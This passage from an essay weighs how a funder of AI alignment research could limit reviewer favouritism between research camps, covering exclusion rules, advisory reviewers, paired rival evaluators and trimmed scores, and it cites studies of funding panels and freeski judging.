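The collaborator in camp B may be the biggest loss under this rule. She knows the applicant's work without sharing its premises, so she could explain it to sceptics. Such people may be scarce. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics and finds that the links between the two fields depend on a handful of people. A collaborator rule would bar someone who writes papers with both sides from reviewing her co-authors' applications in either field.

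### Why barring the applicant's camp is not neutral

If the funder goes further and bars all of camp A, the applicant is left with 15 evaluators from rival camps. Suppose every evaluator adds 0.9 points to proposals from their own camp and takes 0.3 off proposals from other camps. If all 20 score the applicant, the average bias is (5 × 0.9 − 15 × 0.3) / 20, which is zero. Without camp A, it is −0.3. The funder meant only to remove favour, but the exclusion puts her at a disadvantage against an applicant who belongs to no camp.

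If the funder treats every camp this way, each loses 0.3 points and their ranking stays the same. The rule can even help small camps. Suppose camp A has 11 of the 20 evaluators and the others have three each. If everyone scores, camp A's proposals gain 0.36 points and the other camps' proposals lose 0.12. The best argument for the rule is that barring each applicant's own camp removes this gap.

But the argument assumes camps are equally hostile to each other. If the other three camps consider camp A's whole approach irrelevant and take 1.5 points off its proposals, barring camp A's reviewers leaves nobody to answer them. Alignment camps disagree about what the problem is, so uneven hostility seems likely.

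Using only generalists avoids this problem, because it excludes rivals as well as friends. The amount of knowledge lost depends on the proposal. A professor of machine learning could probably judge an experiment on a current model fairly well. It would be much harder to find a generalist who could tell whether a philosophical account of corrigibility is an advance.

### Why the NIH result might not carry over

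Li found that, in biomedicine, close reviewers' knowledge improved funding decisions at least as much as their favouritism harmed them. Alignment differs from biomedicine in several ways that weaken this finding as an argument for keeping close evaluators.

NIH could bar most people with social ties to an applicant and still find others who knew the topic. Alignment has only hundreds of full-time technical researchers, so a person who understands a proposal is much more likely than at NIH to have worked with its author. If our applicant had worked with all five members of camp A, barring her collaborators would bar her whole camp, and the funder would lose their knowledge along with the social ties.

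*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* reports that more than 80% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics, so people do tend to write papers with those who share their outlook. That figure covers two neighbouring fields, though, and camps within alignment could collaborate with each other more or less often.

Evaluators in alignment also have fewer results to learn from. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, sort ten common criteria for judging papers according to whether reviewers can check them when they decide. Only completeness of reporting is fairly easy to check. Reviewers can catch some technical errors, but they have no reliable way to confirm that work is novel or significant. This is also true in biomedicine, but a neurotoxicologist who backed a treatment may later see it fail in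 a trial, whereas an alignment evaluator who backed a method for controlling highly capable systems may have to wait until such systems exist to find out whether it works.

Some alignment claims are easier to settle. Testers can check whether a safeguard stops an attack, and mathematicians can check a proof. But these checks don't show whether the safeguard or the proof addresses the right problem, which is what the camps mostly argue about.

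A close evaluator may therefore be precise about the wrong thing. Suppose camp A values research that explains why models behave as they do, while the funder wants research that will make future systems safe. A camp A evaluator's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with how much a project explains. If explanation has a correlation of 0.5 with future safety, and her scores are related to safety in no other way, then:

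correlation of her scores with safety = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

A generalist whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with safety would choose better than the close evaluator, even though he understands the proposal less well. The close evaluator does better only if the correlation between explanation and safety is above 0.625. That correlation has no established value, and the camps would estimate it very differently.

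Li's model leaves this problem out because it assumes the reviewer and committee agree on what quality is. Her data have a similar limit, because citations can reflect whatever a field likes.

This is a good reason not to let one camp judge alone, but a weaker reason to bar the applicant's camp. The evaluators from B, C and D have their own ideas of success, which could be just as wrong even if they apply them just as precisely.

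### What distant evaluators would judge by

In *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge*, Heimo Müller of the Medical University of Graz warns that reviewers who replace close evaluators will often base their scores on polish and prestige. He draws on almost four decades as an applicant, coordinator and panel member. He partly blames strict conflict rules, which exclude many of the best-qualified reviewers in specialised fields because they have worked with likely applicants. He expects the problem to be worst for the most specialised and novel research.

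Applicants then adapt to what reviewers can see. Consultants write proposals for them, and some claim in their marketing a 65% success rate in one European scheme, about three times the average. Language models can now provide similar polish cheaply. Müller argues that polish is therefore becoming a worse sign of competence while panels still reward it, which pushes more applicants to spend effort on presentation.

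His paper is an insider's account without data, and much of it concerns European consortia with dozens of partners. But the mechanism requires only that most experts have ties to the applicants, which is at least as likely in alignment.

Generalists also have preferences. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes a 2004 study by Guetzkow, Lamont and Mallard, who interviewed members of funding panels in the humanities and social sciences. The funders gave these panels general criteria without defining them, and few members knew the guidelines or showed concern for them. Almost all cared about originality, although only one of the fellowship programmes mentioned it. Panel members described original work partly in terms of character, using words such as "courageous" and "risk-taking".

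Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about computer science. They judge that a reviewer's preferences can affect seven of their ten criteria, and that a reviewer's view of which research deserves to advance can affect eight. In alignment, a machine learning professor may prefer proposals with a benchmark to beat, and a professional grantmaker may prefer clear milestones. Either preference would count against philosophical work on corrigibility, even though neither reviewer belongs to a camp that opposes it. A reviewer from AI ethics might not be neutral either, because the AI ethics and alignment communities disagree about what alignment means.

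The founders of a planned alignment journal want reviewers who are closer to the work they review. *An alignment journal coming soon* describes peer review in alignment as "particularly fragmented" and researchers' time as scarce. *An alignment journal features and policies* proposes matching papers to reviewers by expertise and interest. Using close reviewers is less risky for a journal than for a funder, because a journal judges finished work and can accept one paper without having to reject another.

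Li's estimate that NIH would lose about 3% of citations therefore can't be applied to alignment. Close evaluators are probably less reliable in alignment than at NIH, but so are the people who would replace them, and no study shows which difference is larger. Because the effect of excluding close evaluators is so uncertain, it makes sense to ask whether a milder rule could limit favouritism while keeping their knowledge.

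### Letting close evaluators advise without voting

A funder could ask members of camp A for written critiques and leave the scoring to others. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project does something similar by keeping its sponsors off the panel that assesses full proposals.

Wang and colleagues propose a more general version, mainly for large computer science conferences. Reviewers should not be able to turn their own critiques into recommendations by themselves. Someone independent should first check whether the critique is clear and supported by evidence, and authors should be able to challenge it. If a review sways a decision and later turns out to have been poorly supported, that should stay on the record. They have not tested these principles.

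Taking away a close reviewer's vote may achieve less than expected. The reviewer in Li's model never has a vote, yet her bias carries over fully into the committee's decision unless it is very large. A panel of generalists would be in much the same position if the camp A adviser were the only one who understood the proposal.

The rule should work better when the panel can check the advice. A generalist can check an adviser's claim that another group has already run the experiment, but not her claim that the project addresses the most important question in the field. A funder could ask close evaluators about facts and feasibility, and leave judgments of importance to a panel from several camps. But a close evaluator's knowledge may also be what lets her see why a project matters.

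### How evaluators respond to other people's scores

Advice affects a decision only if the people who receive it change their minds. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports two field experiments on when evaluators change theirs, run at a US medical school with 761 pairs of evaluator and project. In one competition, 277 evaluators judged 47 short ideas for using computation in medicine, with prizes of up to $1,000. In the other, 92 evaluators judged 50 proposals on the body's microbes, with awards of up to $50,000. Evaluators didn't know who the applicants or the other evaluators were.

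After evaluators scored a proposal, the researchers showed most of them a range of invented scores, told them these came from other reviewers, and let them change their own. The researchers chose at random whether to describe the other reviewers as coming from a field like the evaluator's or a different one, such as data science instead of the life sciences.

Compared with evaluators who saw scores around their own, those who saw lower scores reduced theirs by 0.76 points and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45, on scales of eight or nine points. Whether the other reviewers came from the same field changed the result by 0.04 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, an abstract of an earlier version, also reports that intellectual similarity had no measurable effect.

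In the second experiment, evaluators also explained their decisions. When they had seen scores lower than their own, 85% of their comments were about the proposal itself, compared with 74% after higher scores and 62% after similar ones. Lane and colleagues conclude that evaluators responded to criticism by looking for weaknesses they had missed.

The difference between the effects of criticism and praise looks more certain in the main figures than it is. An evaluator who starts near the top of the scale has little room to move up, so the researchers repeated the analysis with middling scores only. Evaluators then lowered their scores by 0.63 points after criticism and raised them by 0.56 after praise, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It grew to 0.40 points when the researchers compared each evaluator's own responses to different proposals. *Gender, Status, and Openness to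 Being Wrong*, a draft by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues about the first experiment, reports that evaluators changed 47% of their scores and were no more likely to do so after criticism than after praise.

Reviewers may also change a score without changing their opinion. As *Prior and Prejudice* (2020) points out about the first experiment, funders usually expect reviewers to reach a consensus, so some may have changed their scores only to reduce the disagreement.

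Even so, the changes were large enough to affect funding. Lane and colleagues separately examined 160 cases in which the invented scores happened to match the real reviewers' scores. Evaluators lowered their scores in 25% of these cases and raised them in 9%. Ranking the proposals by the revised scores instead of the original ones changed 40% of the winners in each competition.

The finding on similarity is limited evidence for an alignment funder. The researchers varied how close the other reviewers were to the evaluator, whereas a funder needs to know how panels treat advice from someone close to the proposal. The evaluators saw scores without reasons and were told only which field the anonymous reviewers supposedly came from. None of them saw scores from a camp they had argued with for years. The experiments still give a funder some reason to doubt that evaluators will discount a colleague's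 scores just because the colleague shares their background.

If criticism influences evaluators more than praise does, an advisory rule would limit a friend's influence more than a rival's. A control researcher who calls a corrigibility proposal useless might lower everyone's scores more than a corrigibility researcher's enthusiasm would raise them. Showing evaluators each other's scores could then favour proposals that nobody strongly dislikes.

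### Pairing evaluators from opposed camps

A pair made up of one evaluator from camp A and one from a rival camp keeps the knowledge of both, and averaging their scores cancels equal and opposite biases. Even without any favour, there is a reason to mix camps, because people who think alike tend to make the same mistakes. The draft on the first experiment draws on a formula for how much this limits a group. If each evaluator's scores have a correlation of v with true quality, and any two evaluators' scores have a correlation of r with each other, then for the average of n evaluators:

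accuracy of the average = v × √(n / (1 + (n − 1) × r))

The table takes v to be 0.4 and assumes, for illustration, that r is 0.5 within a camp and 0.25 between camps.

| Number of evaluators | All from one camp | All from different camps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Very many | 0.57 | 0.80 |

Mixing reviewers from different camps helps a panel of two only slightly, but a larger panel drawn from one camp soon stops improving as reviewers are added. The benefit of mixing depends on each camp being equally good at judging quality. If one camp has misunderstood the problem, adding its members could make the panel's average judgment worse.

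Teplitskiy and colleagues cite Batchelor and Dua's 1995 study of economic forecasts as evidence that mixing helps in practice. Forecasts averaged across economists from different schools of thought were more accurate than those averaged across economists with more similar backgrounds. Batchelor and Dua could compare the forecasts with actual inflation, but nobody can yet check most disputes between alignment camps against a known outcome.

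With four camps, the funder must also decide which one counts as the opposite of camp A. Camp B may object that the proposal proves nothing about future systems, while camp C may object that it won't stop a model from doing harm. The funder's choice of second evaluator therefore partly determines which objection the applicant will face. The funder could rotate the rival camps or use one evaluator from each, which would take more of the evaluators' time.

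The funder should collect both scores before either evaluator sees the other's. Suppose the friend gives 8 and the rival gives 4, for an average of 6. If they then see each other's scores and respond as the evaluators in the medical school experiments did, the friend's score drops to 7.24, the rival's rises to 4.45 and the average falls to about 5.85. That small change is enough to matter near a funding line.

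### Dropping the highest and lowest scores

Trimming means leaving the most extreme scores out of the average. Suppose five evaluators from other camps give a proposal 5, 5, 4, 4 and 3, and a camp A evaluator who thinks it deserves 6 gives it 9. Her exaggeration raises the ordinary average from 4.5 to 5. If the funder drops the highest and lowest scores, the average is 4.5 whether she gives 6 or 9.

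Trimming doesn't remove her influence completely. If she gave the proposal a 4 because she thought it deserved no more, the trimmed average would be 4.25. If she gave it a 9 instead, the funder would drop her score but keep a 5 it would otherwise have dropped, and the average would rise to 4.5.

Evaluators might also exaggerate less if they know that the funder will drop extreme scores. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) looked for this effect in 29,383 scores from freeski halfpipe, a sport in which skiers perform tricks in a channel of snow. Judges score each run out of 100, and one of them may come from the skier's country. Organisers averaged the scores of five judges until the 2018/19 season, when they moved to six or occasionally seven judges and began dropping the highest and lowest scores.

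Before the change, judges gave their compatriots 0.37 points more than the other judges gave for the same run. Afterwards the difference was 0.13 points. These are the scores before any trimming, so the fall would have to come from the judges and not from the trimming. But the fall of 0.24 points has a standard error of 0.17, so it could be due to chance. It also varied greatly between events, with the favour falling from 0.64 to 0.11 points in men's finals but staying at almost half a point in women's finals.

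Two other changes could also have reduced the measured favour. Krumer and colleagues calculate that the extra judge alone could have reduced it by at most 20%, well short of the 66% reduction they found. The other change was an automatic alert, introduced around the 2019/20 season, that warns the head judge about large gaps between scores. It could have restrained biased judges even without trimming, but they don't estimate its effect.

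Unlike alignment evaluators, halfpipe judges also apply common criteria to a run they have all just watched, and the published results show whose scores the organisers dropped. An alignment evaluator whose scores stay private has less of a reputation to protect.

Trimming also discards information if an extreme score is right. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) examines whether one high score can predict something that the panel's average doesn't. It warns that disagreement between reviewers isn't enough to show this, since it can be noise. The question matters more in alignment than in halfpipe judging, because the one high score will often come from the only evaluator who shares the applicant's approach. If she gave the proposal a 9 because she saw something the others missed, trimming her score removes her judgment almost as completely as excluding her camp would.

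The rule does little against a dominant camp. If five of six evaluators belong to camp A and each adds a point to its proposals, dropping the highest score leaves four scores with the same bias. A funder could reduce both problems by capping each camp's share of the panel and trimming scores only when at least two evaluators have worked on the approach, but many alignment applications get too few evaluators for that.
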